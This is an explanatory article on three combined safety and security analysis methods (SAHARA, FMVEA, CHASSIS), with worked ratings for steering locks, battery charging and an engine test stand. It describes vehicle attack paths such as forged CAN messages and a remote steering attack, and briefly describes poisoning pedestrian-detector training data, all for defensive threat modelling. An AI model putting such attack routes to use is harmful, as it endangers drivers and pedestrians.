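# SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS: combined safety and security analysis for machine-learning systems

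## Why analyse accidents and attacks together?

SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS, published between 2012 and 2015, are three methods for finding out early in a system's design how it could hurt people. Each covers accidents and deliberate attacks in one analysis, whereas engineers had mostly used separate analyses and separate teams. SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment) extends the car industry's standard hazard analysis. FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) extends a table of component failures, and CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) extends a kind of diagram from software engineering. Readers need to know those older techniques and STRIDE, a checklist of attacks, to follow the three methods.

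### What each analysis looks for

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm to people, whatever caused it. Steering that locks at speed is an example. A hazard analysis looks for failures and errors that could cause a hazard, such as worn parts, software faults or human mistakes.

A threat analysis looks for threats, which are possible deliberate actions by an attacker that would damage the system or those who depend on it. To carry out a threat, the attacker needs a vulnerability, which is a weakness they can exploit. Carmakers now call this work threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), a term from the standard ISO/SAE 21434, which was published in 2021, after all three methods.

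*Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from its surroundings. The vocabulary is less settled than this distinction suggests. Working for the US road safety agency, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) compared six standards in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* and found that their definitions of a hazard vary. In security, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues concede in *Threat Modeling* that the word "threat" is open to interpretation.

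An electronic steering lock shows what separate hazard and threat analyses can miss. The lock is a bolt that blocks the steering column of a parked car and withdraws when the driver wants to set off. *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain* analyses such a lock on paper. The hazard analysis identifies the obvious danger, that the bolt closes while the car is moving and the driver loses control of the steering. The threat analysis identifies several ways an attacker could close it. A device in the car's diagnostic socket can send the message that the engine is off. The gateway between the car's networks relays this message to the lock, and the bolt closes even if the car is moving. The same device can send a command meant for testing the lock in workshops, which also works on a moving car. An attacker outside the car can use a transmitter to broadcast malformed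 traffic messages that overflow a buffer in the navigation unit, and from there send either the engine-off message or the test command.

A team that does only a hazard analysis will list locked steering, but it will look for what could break, and in the first two routes nothing is broken. If the team does only a threat analysis, it will list the forged message, but "engine off" looks like a nuisance until someone connects it with a car at motorway speed. Analysts can spot the dangerous event by comparing the two lists, as the steering-lock analysis does by recording a hazard against every threat. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, which introduced FMVEA, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues propose a joint method because analysts can otherwise overlook vulnerabilities that lead to safety-critical events.

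Such events also happen in real systems. *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* (Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues, 2017) cites an attack on the tram system in Łódź, Poland, that derailed four trams and injured twelve people.

Considering attackers leaves the hazards the same, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, but the judgement of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident may have to change. A safety engineer may reasonably ignore a flaw that needs a one-in-a-billion coincidence to cause harm, but Hernan and colleagues note that an attacker sets up those conditions on purpose.

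Safety and security remedies can also conflict. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a ship whose engines had a temporary high-efficiency mode that anybody on board could switch on. The security engineers proposed a password, with a lock-out after repeated wrong entries. The safety engineers saw that the crew would need the mode under great stress, when a lock-out could endanger them. The two groups agreed on a physical lock on the room door instead, and the security engineers accepted that nobody could tell afterwards who had changed the mode. In a second case, a safety remedy raised a security concern. Safety engineers used a wireless link to replace cabling that weakened a fuel tank, and security engineers had to check what information the link might leak.

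There is also a case against merging the two analyses. Asplund and colleagues report the objection that a unified method can compromise the techniques of both disciplines, and they add the expense of training engineers outside their own field. They find most ways of joining the disciplines costly, intrusive and useful only once a design is well advanced. They propose a quick cross-check between the two teams instead, and estimate that it would save 20% (0.16 × 0.05 × 25). In one ordinary project, 16% of the requirements concerned security and 5% of those interacted with safety in unexpected ways, while late rework can cost up to 25 times the original work. The 20% is best treated as an upper limit, because 25 is the worst case, and it rests on a single project. It suggests that unexpected interactions are few but expensive, which supports looking for them early but does not favour any particular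 method.

### The HARA and its ratings

SAHARA is derived from the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) that the standard ISO 26262 defines for road vehicles. In a HARA, the analyst takes a function of the vehicle, asks how it could go wrong in different driving situations, and rates each resulting hazard on three scales. The descriptions below follow *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain*.

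| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible, e.g. an earthquake | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability, e.g. the car is on tow | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability, e.g. snow and ice | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability, e.g. stop-and-go traffic | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
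| 4 | (no such class) | High probability, e.g. a highway | (no such class) |

Together the three classes determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D and sets how rigorous development must be. ISO 26262 gives the combinations in a table, which is equivalent to adding the three class numbers when all are above zero. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower totals are labelled QM, for quality management, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality process is enough.

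For the steering lock that closes on a highway, a plausible rating is S3, E4 and C3. The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. If the column is already blocked when the driver pulls away, the driver can stop the car by braking, so the controllability rating drops to C1. With S1 and E4, the sum is 6 and the hazard is QM. The analyst derives a safety goal, the top-level safety requirement, from each hazard that receives an ASIL. Here the goal would be that the lock must not close while the car is moving.

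The ratings are judgements. Van Eikema Hommes recommends experiments to support the exposure and controllability ratings with more data, and suggests using severity alone where no valid probability exists. Exposure is also the rating least suited to attacks. A fault that is deadly and uncontrollable, but only in a car on tow, scores 3 + 1 + 3 for severity, exposure and controllability, which gives ASIL A. The exposure score is low because a random fault will seldom coincide with a tow, but an attacker who can see the car can choose that moment.

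### The FMEA and the misuse case

The HARA starts from the vehicle and its functions. Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, the parent of FMVEA, starts from the parts. The US Department of Defense developed it in the 1950s to make military equipment more reliable. Analysts divide the system into components and fill in a table, one row for each way in which a component can fail. Schmittner and colleagues take the column definitions from the standard IEC 60812:

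- the failure cause is why the item failed;
- the failure mode is the manner in which it fails;
- the failure effect is the consequence for the item's operation, function or status;
- the severity grades how much that effect matters to the item, its surroundings and its operator.

For the steering lock, one row might list "bolt extends without a command" as the failure mode, a short circuit in the motor's electronics as the cause and loss of steering as the effect, with the highest severity. Where they can, analysts also estimate how often the failure occurs, then use severity and frequency to decide which rows to address first. The technique suits hardware, whose failure modes and probabilities engineers usually know well. It is harder to apply to software because software's failure modes are more complex and less certain. The plain table also doesn't cover attackers who deliberately make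 the bolt extend.

CHASSIS starts from the misuse case, which comes from software engineering. A use case describes something a user does with a system, such as a driver unlocking the steering, and designers draw it as an oval joined to a stick figure. In work published from 2000 on, Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl adapted this into the misuse case, which describes something the system should not allow and who or what causes it. For example, an oval labelled "lock the steering while driving" can be joined to an attacker. In CHASSIS the figure can also be a faulty system, so the same notation covers accidents. Misuse cases have no rating scales and are used to help people from different trades discuss what must not happen.

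### STRIDE

Threat analysts needed a method that didn't depend on which attacks they happened to think of. STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for its own software, is a checklist of six kinds of threat, each of which violates one property that a secure system should have. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's product teams with their threat analyses, writes that the company used to ask developers to brainstorm and found that brainstorming went much better with some structure. The properties and meanings in the table follow his chart, and the last column applies them to a car.

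| Threat | Property violated | Meaning | In a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | A plugged-in device poses as the engine controller |
| Tampering | Integrity | Modifying data or code | Someone alters the steering lock's software |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying an action one has performed | A mechanic denies having sent a test command, and no log exists |
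| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to someone not authorised to see it | A thief reads out where the car usually parks |
| Denial of service | Availability | Denying or degrading service | A flood of messages keeps the brake command from arriving |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining capabilities without authorisation | A rigged audio file gives an attacker control of the entertainment unit, and with it the ability to reset the steering lock |

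To apply the list, analysts draw the system as a diagram of processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, then check each element for the threats that apply to it. Hernan and colleagues check processes for all six threats, data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and outside parties for spoofing and repudiation. They acknowledge that nobody can yet show that components which each resist spoofing will still resist it once combined into a larger system, and that many threats appear only at that point. STRIDE also identifies only the security property that a threat violates, not the consequences, such as whether a loss of integrity in a message loses a driver some money or kills a pedestrian. SAHARA and FMVEA both use the STRIDE checklist and add an analysis of these consequences.

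### Three methods and the order of work

CHASSIS, the oldest of the three methods, was proposed by Raspotnig, Karpati and Katta (2012) in *A Combined Process for Elicitation and Analysis of Safety and Security Requirements*. They tried it on a remote control tower for airports, and it is still used mainly in air traffic management. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Vienna University of Technology introduced FMVEA in 2014. Its first example was an industrial test stand for engines, and applications to vehicles came soon after. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015), from Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL List, combines the HARA with STRIDE in a method designed for the car industry.

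Chockalingam and colleagues found seven combined methods in the literature and classified them as sequential or non-sequential, depending on whether the safety and security assessments follow a set order. SAHARA is sequential because analysts first carry out an ordinary HARA, then look for threats, and then ask which threats could violate the safety goals. FMVEA is non-sequential because failures and attacks go into the same table and either may come first. CHASSIS is also non-sequential because analysts can draw accidental and malicious misuse cases in any order.

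The choice of method matters most for how a company organises the work. A carmaker that follows ISO 26262 already has a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), and with SAHARA its safety team can finish it before the security team begins. FMVEA and CHASSIS require the two teams to share a table or a diagram, so they must agree early about what the components are and what counts as harm.

All three methods date from a time when engineers mostly specified a system's behaviour themselves, in code or circuit diagrams. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images so that a car can brake by itself. Such components can fail or be attacked in ways that the older techniques did not consider. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a learned component produce a wrong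 output. For instance, a pattern printed on a coat can make the network miss the person wearing it. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker could delete the labels from some of the pedestrians in the training images, long before anyone installs the network in a car.

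## How does SAHARA add security threats to a vehicle hazard analysis?

SAHARA keeps the car industry's hazard analysis unchanged and adds a separate scale for rating security threats. Two unrelated hazard analysis methods are also called SAHARA: a "structured approach" from Sören Kemmann's 2015 thesis and a "simulation-aided" one.

### The five steps

Chockalingam and colleagues break the method down as follows:

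1. Analysts carry out an ordinary HARA. Each hazard receives an ASIL, a safety goal and a safe state, which is the condition the system should fall back to when something goes wrong.
2. They use STRIDE to find the ways in which someone could attack the system.
3. They score each threat for the resources it requires (R), the know-how it requires (K) and its criticality (T).
4. They combine the three scores into a security level, the SecL.
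5. They pass the threats that may violate a safety goal, those with T above 2, to the safety team for further analysis.

SAHARA's demonstration case was a battery management system, the electronics that monitor a hybrid or electric car's battery cells and control their charging. Two later papers that Macher co-wrote analyse the same kind of system. Neither uses SAHARA, but together they provide the material to illustrate its steps.

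*Systematic Pattern Approach for Safety and Security Co-engineering in the Automotive Domain* (Amorim, Martin and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the first step with a hazard in which the system wrongly estimates the battery's charging status. The charger then supplies too much energy, and the overcharged battery can explode. The paper rates the hazard S3 for severity, E4 for exposure, because cars are often parked and charging, and C2 for controllability. These ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. The safety goal is to estimate the status correctly while charging, and the safe state is reached by disconnecting the high-voltage battery and alerting the driver.

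In the second step, analysts go through a diagram of the system element by element. Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this on a steering controller in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*. The driver-assistance computer sends the controller a requested steering angle over the car's internal network. Because that request is a data flow, the analysts check it for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They then write a plausible scenario for each threat. Dobaj and colleagues advise leaving out the technical details of the attack at this stage.

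The battery has a counterpart to the steering request, namely the message in which the management system tells the charging unit how much power to deliver. Martin, Bramberger and colleagues, in *Safety and Security Co-Engineering and Argumentation Framework*, look for ways in which this request could become excessive. They use STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the commands a controller can give and works back to what could make them unsafe. Their scenarios include these:

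- The car's owner alters the software so that a battery not built for fast charging charges fast anyway. The battery is leased, so the owner doesn't care how long it lasts.
- A workshop fits temperature sensors with a lower resolution and hacks the control system to accept them.
- Someone manipulates the communication between the car and the charging unit, or the central system that manages the chargers.

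All three are tampering under STRIDE. The owner's hack is a good example to score because the attacker is the person most likely to be next to the car.

| Factor | What the analyst judges | The owner's charging hack |
|---|---|---|
| Resources (R) | What equipment the attack takes | A tool that can rewrite the control unit's software. Access to the car costs the owner nothing |
| Know-how (K) | What the attacker has to know | How the battery software works out its charging request, which is more than an ordinary driver knows |
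| Criticality (T) | How bad the result would be | Overcharging can cause a fire or an explosion, so T is above 2 |

The SecL rises with criticality and falls as an attack demands more equipment or knowledge. The owner's hack therefore scores lower than an equally dangerous attack that anybody could carry out with a mobile phone, and higher than an equally demanding one that only disabled the charging display. To turn such judgements into numbers, an analyst needs the definitions of the levels and the table that combines them, which are in the 2015 paper by Macher and colleagues. They intend the SecL to guide how many countermeasures a threat deserves.

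### What happens at the hand-over

T alone determines whether a threat is passed to the safety team. This is sensible, because a rule based on the SecL could exclude a deadly attack that was difficult to carry out, such as one that needed a laboratory and an expert.

The owner's hack crosses this threshold, so the safety team has to compare it with the safety goal, which was to estimate the charging status correctly. That goal came from considering a sensor fault. But software altered for faster charging may estimate the status correctly and still request more power than the cells can take. The attack could then cause the explosion without violating the goal as written. The team would have to add a second goal, for instance that the system must never request more power than the battery can safely absorb.

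The safe state also looks weaker, because alerting the driver helps when the driver doesn't know that something is wrong, and here the driver caused the problem deliberately. The controllability rating of C2 becomes doubtful too, since it assumes that the driver will try to prevent the harm. Disconnecting the battery still works, unless the owner's changes have also affected the code that disconnects it.

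Martin and colleagues similarly conclude from their own analysis that a safety team that considers only faults in the electronics would miss the user who modifies the car. SAHARA brings that user to the safety team's attention by passing threats to the safety analysis. However, it passes information only in that direction, and the remedies that either team then chooses can create new problems for the other.

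Amorim and colleagues deal with this by adding a loop. Safety engineers choose their measures first, and security engineers then look for weaknesses in the nearly finished design, including any that the safety measures introduced. The two groups then take turns checking only what has changed, until neither needs another modification. A security measure might, for example, slow communication between two components so much that a command arrives late. A team could run this loop after SAHARA's fifth step, although it isn't a revision of SAHARA.

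Chockalingam and colleagues call SAHARA sequential, whereas Amorim and colleagues describe it as combining safety and security analysis in parallel. Either approach is workable. The STRIDE analysis requires a diagram of the system but not the list of hazards, so two teams could work at the same time until the fifth step, when the security team needs the safety goals.

Chockalingam and colleagues also say that SAHARA identifies risks but doesn't analyse them. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of risk analysis, which includes estimating the level of risk, because their own list of SAHARA's steps has analysts rate every hazard and every threat. They are more convincing when they find that the method doesn't extend to risk evaluation, where a team compares its ratings with agreed criteria and decides what to treat. *strideSEA* (2025), which proposes a rival approach built on STRIDE,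 similarly criticises SAHARA because its analysis of impact is qualitative and doesn't lead analysts to recommend any security controls. A team may learn from a SecL that a threat deserves several countermeasures, but it has to use another source to choose them.

### Two ratings with no exchange rate

After the hand-over, the owner's hack has a SecL and the hazard it leads to has an ASIL of C. The ASIL sets how rigorous development must be, while the SecL reflects how easy and how critical an attack is. None of the five steps converts one rating into the other, so a team can't tell from them whether a threat at a given SecL is acceptable for a safety goal at ASIL C, or whether to work next on a hard attack with a deadly result or an easy one that ruins batteries.

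A single rating for safety and security would make planning easier but hide the difference between them. The steering controller that Dobaj and colleagues analyse has two processing units, both developed to ASIL D requirements. This reduces the chance that a unit computes the wrong steering angle, but doesn't by itself help it recognise that a correctly formatted command came from an attacker. Even a flawlessly built controller will carry out such a command. Raising the ASIL in response to a threat can therefore be expensive without making the attack any harder.

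The separation creates a risk of counting the same factor twice or not at all. The SecL accounts for harm to people through T and for likelihood through R and K, while the ASIL accounts for them through severity and exposure. If the safety team receives a threat and rates the resulting hazard in the usual way, it counts likelihood again through exposure, which relies on an assumption that doesn't suit attackers.

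### When the attacker chooses the situation

The exposure rating is based on the assumption that faults occur by chance, which is why the deadly fault in a car on tow received only ASIL A. If an attacker waits until the car is on tow, the attack always happens in that situation, so E4 is the more accurate rating. The sum then rises from 7 to 10, which gives ASIL D.

Correcting the exposure rating changes nothing in the battery case, because Amorim and colleagues had already chosen E4. The problem arises in rare situations, where a HARA assigns low exposure ratings and engineers therefore put in less effort.

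Dobaj and colleagues describe a three-stage remote attack on a car that was on the market at the time. The attackers first read the internal messages of another car of the same model through its diagnostic socket to learn how its parts communicate. They then used known weaknesses in the firewall of the target car's gateway, the computer that connects it to the outside world, to gain full control of the gateway. Finally, they sent forged messages into the internal network, some containing steering commands like those of the parking assistant and others reporting that the car was moving at less than 5 km/h. The steering controller accepts parking commands only at low speed, so the false speed reports made it accept them on a fast road.

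In a HARA, analysts might rate unwanted steering by the parking assistant S1, E4 and C1, because the function works only below 5 km/h, where a driver can simply brake. The sum is 6, so the hazard is QM. The same steering movement at motorway speed might deserve S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D. Setting exposure to its maximum doesn't correct the first rating, because E4 is already the maximum. The severity and controllability ratings are wrong because the analysts judged them for a low-speed situation that the attackers had only simulated.

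SAHARA can catch this if the analysts judge T by the worst situation an attacker could bring about. A forged speed message then scores high enough to go to the safety team. If they judge T only by the situations already in the HARA, the parking assistant looks harmless in both analyses. The five steps don't specify which approach to use. A team would be wise to decide in writing before scoring starts, and to rate every hazard that comes from a threat without lowering the rating for rare situations. Van Eikema Hommes similarly suggests relying on severity alone where no valid probability exists.

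### When attacks get cheaper

R and K are used in place of the probability of an attack. This is practical because a design team can judge what tools and knowledge an attack takes, but has no statistics on attacks against a car that doesn't exist yet. The weakness is that both can fall after the analysis is finished.

The remote steering attack shows one way the know-how required for an attack can fall. The attackers gained most of their knowledge from a different car of the same model. Once somebody has worked out the messages, later attackers can use the results on every car of that model. The owner's charging hack could become easier in the same way. The first owner has to understand the battery software, but later owners might only have to download a file and plug in a cheap adapter. The SecL from the design stage is then too low, even though the battery and its software have not changed.

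According to *ACTISM* (2024), a proposal for keeping a car's security model up to date, automotive systems typically last 10 to 20 years or more, and new types of attack that nobody anticipated in the first assessment can appear in that time. A SecL is therefore best treated as an estimate for the date it was made. Repeating the third and fourth steps after a published attack takes little work, because the list of threats already exists.

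T doesn't fall in this way, which is another good reason for the hand-over to depend on it. A team that didn't notice a cheap adapter had become available would still have passed the overcharging threat to its safety colleagues years earlier.

R and K also describe what an attack requires, not what a particular attacker already has. In one of Martin and colleagues' scenarios, a malicious manufacturer saves money by fitting too few temperature sensors for a reliable reading. This attack would be very demanding for an outsider, but the manufacturer already has the factory, the drawings and the staff. Workshops similarly already have diagnostic tools. A SecL built from R, K and T also leaves out motive, so it gives no more weight to the many people who might want their own battery to charge in half the time than to the few who want to set fire to a stranger's.

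Later work has changed the scoring, though not specifically to address this point. According to *strideSEA*, one extension of SAHARA ranks threats with an adapted version of DREAD, a Microsoft scheme that considers damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Reproducibility and affected users are relevant to attacks that spread from one car to a whole model line. SAHARA's own developers instead added serviceability to safety and security in *A Comprehensive Safety, Security, and Serviceability Assessment Method* (Macher, Höller and colleagues, 2015), published in the same year as the original paper.

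### SAHARA and the TARA of ISO/SAE 21434

When SAHARA appeared, the car industry had a standard for hazard analysis, ISO 26262, but none for threat analysis. The first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011, doesn't explicitly consider security. According to *A Systematic Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methodologies* (Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues, 2023), the guidebook SAE J3061 contained a first draft of the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and recommended STRIDE, which then became part of many automotive methods. ISO/SAE 21434 followed with the standardised version of the TARA. Benyahya, Lenard and colleagues name OCTAVE, which assesses an organisation's cyber risks, and EVITA, a European project's method for vehicles, as its foundations. They don't name SAHARA, so the TARA is better described as a related method than as SAHARA's successor.

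SAHARA starts from a finished HARA and leads back to the safety goals, whereas a TARA starts from assets, the parts of a system whose compromise could harm a stakeholder. That harm may be physical, financial, operational or a loss of privacy. The standard's methods for rating attack feasibility also cover more than R and K. One of them considers the time an attack takes, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the component, the window of opportunity and the equipment. R corresponds to equipment, and K to expertise and knowledge of the component, but SAHARA doesn't score time or the window of opportunity. The window of opportunity would matter for the charging hack, because an owner has the car every night and a stranger may have it for only a few minutes.

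A carmaker can't use SAHARA instead of a TARA, because United Nations vehicle regulations and ISO/SAE 21434 make a TARA mandatory (Benyahya, Collen and colleagues, *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*). But it may be possible to use SAHARA within a TARA. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes the standard as setting out high-level principles for such methods. Shortly before the standard was published, Dobaj and colleagues found that it contained no binding scheme for classifying risks, and named SAHARA and HEAVENS as two methods that could provide one.

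They then chose HEAVENS for their case study, even though Macher was one of them. HEAVENS rates a threat's impact on safety, finances, vehicle operation, and privacy and legislation, which is close to what a TARA has to cover. It combines this impact with a threat level to give a rating that, like SAHARA's, is called a security level (SecL). The two SecLs come from different inputs, so a team that receives ratings from a supplier should check which one it has.

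Later work has kept the idea of starting from the hazard analysis more than the details of the scoring. *Technical Report* (2022), on automating threat analysis for vehicle software, derives security results from a HARA, models threats with STRIDE, and compares its approach with SAHARA. It also cites a 2019 proposal by engineers at the supplier Bosch to derive TARA results from HARA results. *ACTISM* criticizes a study that used STRIDE together with SAHARA for not modeling the attacks themselves. STRIDE is also still in use. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) recommends it for identifying threats in a TARA and proposes connecting it to a public catalogue of attack patterns. These publications by researchers and engineers show that SAHARA remains a reference point for new methods, but they provide little evidence of how many carmakers score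 their threats with R, K and T.

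## How does FMVEA put failures and attacks in one table?

FMVEA covers failures and attacks in a single table, without a hand-over like SAHARA's. Analysts take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail and the ways someone can attack it, and follow both to their effects on the whole system. This works because, as Schmittner and colleagues point out, an attack unfolds in steps that resemble those of a failure.

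### Two chains with the same end

Schmittner and colleagues take the FMEA's chain of failure cause, failure mode and failure effect, and set a second chain for attacks beside it. Applied to the electronic steering lock, the two chains look like this:

| | Failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it possible | Failure cause: a short circuit in the motor's electronics | Vulnerability: the gateway relays an engine-off message that comes from the diagnostic socket |
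| What sets it off | A random event | Threat agent: someone who plugs a device into the socket |
| How it goes wrong | Failure mode: the bolt extends without a command | Threat mode: spoofing, because the device poses as the engine controller |
| What follows | Failure effect: the driver can't steer | Threat effect: the driver can't steer |
| How likely it is | Failure frequency | Attack probability |

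The vulnerability corresponds to the failure cause. It may lie in the hardware, the software or the network, as when anyone can still reprogram a microcontroller because whoever commissioned it skipped a step. A vulnerability causes no harm until someone exploits it, so the attack chain needs an extra link, the threat agent. The closest equivalent in the failure chain is the random event that makes a part fail, but a threat agent has a motive and an aim. Schmittner and colleagues list hackers, computer criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders as threat agents. They treat a vulnerability without a threat agent as a negligible risk.

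The list of insiders' motives includes revenge and money, but also unintentional errors and omissions, which a safety engineer would call human error. If the safety and security teams did separate analyses, each might leave such an event to the other. In a joint table, they can record it before agreeing which team is responsible for it.

The threat mode is the way a component's security fails, including which security property the attacker violates, such as integrity. The threat effect is what the system loses as a result, which may be its reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. Analysts have to work out how a threat mode leads to an effect in each system, because the same mode can be harmless in some systems and deadly in others.

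Engineers have little experience of attacks on a system they are still designing, so FMVEA uses the six STRIDE categories as generic threat modes. The analyst works out what each category would mean for a given component. For a measuring device, "spoofing" means that an attacker poses as the device and communicates with the rest of the system.

### The order of the steps

Chockalingam and colleagues divide the method into eight steps:

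1. Analysts study the system's functions to obtain a list of its components.
2. They choose one component.
3. They identify its failure modes and threat modes.
4. They work out the effect of each mode.
5. They rate the severity of that effect.
6. They look for what could bring it about: failure causes on one side, vulnerabilities and threat agents on the other.
7. They estimate the probability of the failure or attack.
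8. They combine severity and probability into a risk number.

The analysts then return to the second step for the next component. They treat failures and attacks separately only in the third step, when they look for modes. Schmittner and colleagues combine both viewpoints when they analyse effects and causes, because a security problem can change a safety risk and vice versa.

This order puts effects before causes, which suits an early design. The analysts can write "someone poses as the measuring device" without knowing of a specific weakness. They can then establish whether that would matter before they search for weaknesses. If they began with known vulnerabilities, they would have little to write about a device whose software doesn't exist yet.

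### Scoring an attack

For failures, analysts can often use known failure rates. For attacks, Schmittner and colleagues add up four scores from 1 to 3:

attack probability = (motivation + capabilities) + (reachability + unusualness)

The first pair describes the attacker, and its sum is called the threat properties. The second pair describes the target, and its sum is the system susceptibility.

| Score | Motivation | Capabilities | Reachability | Unusualness |
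|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunity target | Low | No network | Restricted |
| 2 | Mildly interested | Medium | Private network | Commercially available |
| 3 | Main target | High | Public network | Standard |

"Unusualness" is a misleading name, because a high score means the system is common. A standard product scores 3 because attackers are likely to know it already, and a restricted one scores 1 because they would have to work harder to find its flaws. Reachability is 3 for a system connected directly to the internet, where a search engine such as Shodan can find it. It is 2 if attackers can reach the system only through another network connected to the internet.

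Each pair adds up to between 2 and 6, so the total runs from 4 to 12. The total ranks attacks by likelihood but isn't a probability, so a score of 12 doesn't mean an attack is three times as likely as one that scores 4. The idea of adding such scores comes from DREAD, the Microsoft scheme that one extension of SAHARA also adapted, and from a likelihood rating method published by OWASP, a software security organisation.

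FMVEA scores what a particular attacker has and wants, so it includes the motive that SAHARA omits. The same attack can therefore receive several scores, one for each kind of attacker. The disadvantage is that FMVEA doesn't score how difficult the attack itself is, except by counting unusual systems as harder to attack. This omission affects the results in the example in the FMVEA paper.

### The engine test stand

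Schmittner and colleagues try the method on a test stand for engines in an industrial plant. One or more measuring devices record how an engine behaves. Staff configure the devices and read the results at a local control panel. The devices also store data about their own condition, which a remote backend can query over the GSM mobile phone network to plan maintenance. Measurements and configuration data should be readable and writable only on site.

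The analysis starts from the system's purpose, dependable measurements, and breaks it down into 13 functions. A matrix assigns nine of them to the measuring device, three to the control panel and one to the backend. A second matrix records which devices communicate. The measuring device communicates with both the control panel and the backend, which don't communicate with each other. These links matter because an attacker can only impersonate a device that communicates with something.

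The published excerpt covers one component, the measuring device, and one threat mode, spoofing. That single combination already has four different effects:

| Row | Vulnerability and attack | What the attacker does | System status | Effect on the system | Severity | Insider | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No device verification; the attacker gets between the devices with physical access | Sends false measurements | Normal operation | No longer reliable | Critical | 8 | 7 |
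| 2 | GSM connection; the attacker imitates a base station | Sends false data on the device's condition | Remote query | No longer available, because of unnecessary maintenance | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | GSM connection; the attacker imitates a base station | Intercepts login credentials | Remote query | Integrity damaged | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | No device verification; the attacker gets between the devices with physical access | Intercepts configuration changes | Configuration change | Unreliable and potentially unsafe | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

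The paper's explanation assigns the GSM weakness to rows 1 and 2 and physical access to rows 3 and 4, which differs from its table. The table's version, used here, fits the system better because condition data and remote logins travel over GSM, while measurements and configurations stay on site.

An insider is highly determined but has little hacking experience, which gives 3 for motivation and 1 for capabilities, a total of 4. A hacker attacks whatever target is available but has better technical knowledge, which gives 1 for motivation and 2 for capabilities, a total of 3. The internal link is a private network built from commercially available parts, so its susceptibility is 2 + 2 = 4. The GSM link is publicly accessible and also uses commercially available parts, so its susceptibility is 3 + 2 = 5. An insider on the internal link (4 + 4) and a hacker on the GSM link (3 + 5) therefore both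 score 8.

Row 4 shows how a security problem can become a safety problem even though no component has failed. The control panel sends a new configuration, but the attacker intercepts it and sends back a forged confirmation that it arrived. The staff now believe that all the measuring devices have the same settings, when one still has the old ones. The stand can tilt an engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one device runs a different measuring cycle during the tilt, the conflicting commands could destroy both the engine and the stand.

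The severity ratings cover consequences for the system's dependability but not for privacy. The rating in row 2 also seems too lenient. The paper explains that an attacker can make a device appear either worse or better than it is. A device that appears worse causes unnecessary maintenance, which reduces production time, and the paper rates this case as marginal. A device that appears better may keep a defect that nobody notices. A defective measuring device could produce wrong measurements, which row 1 lists as critical. It would be better to split row 2 and rate the two cases separately.

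The probability scores are also odd. The attack in rows 2 and 3 requires a fake base station, which takes radio equipment and technical skill. Yet the insider, whose capabilities are low, scores 9 for this attack, while the more skilled hacker scores 8. The formula adds motivation and capabilities, so the insider's strong motivation makes up for the missing skill. In practice, a motivated attacker who doesn't understand the equipment would still have to learn to use it or find help.

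Physical access presents a similar problem, because none of the four scores measures it, although the authors mention easy access as one reason insiders are dangerous. For rows 1 and 4, a hacker would have to break into the plant, while an insider works there. The insider's total is one point higher than the hacker's in every row, whether the attack takes place inside the plant or over the mobile network. All eight totals lie between 7 and 9, partly because 51 of the 81 possible combinations of four scores add up to 7, 8 or 9.

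FMVEA handles the operating situation better than SAHARA does. Its system status column records when an attack would work, for instance during a configuration change. Unlike the exposure rating in a HARA, however, FMVEA's formula does not lower the result for a status that occurs rarely.

### A failure in the same table

All four published rows describe attacks, so the excerpt doesn't show failures and attacks together, which is the purpose of the method. A failure row could describe a sensor in the measuring device that drifts with age and produces false readings. As in row 1, the system would no longer be reliable, and the severity would be critical.

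With the two rows side by side, a team can compare remedies. If the control panel checks the device's identity, it can reject the impostor, but it will still accept wrong readings from the genuine device with the drifting sensor. Comparing the readings with those of a second device could expose both problems. Two teams with separate tables might each pay for a remedy without noticing that one measure could help with both.

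According to Schmittner, Ma and Gruber, an FMVEA produces safety-motivated security goals and better coordination between safety and security goals. For example, a team could derive from row 4 the goal that no device may confirm a configuration change unless the control panel has verified the device's identity. The 2014 paper suggests either a communication protocol with built-in security or physical protection of the cable. Protecting the cable would not secure the mobile link, so rows 2 and 3 would need a separate measure.

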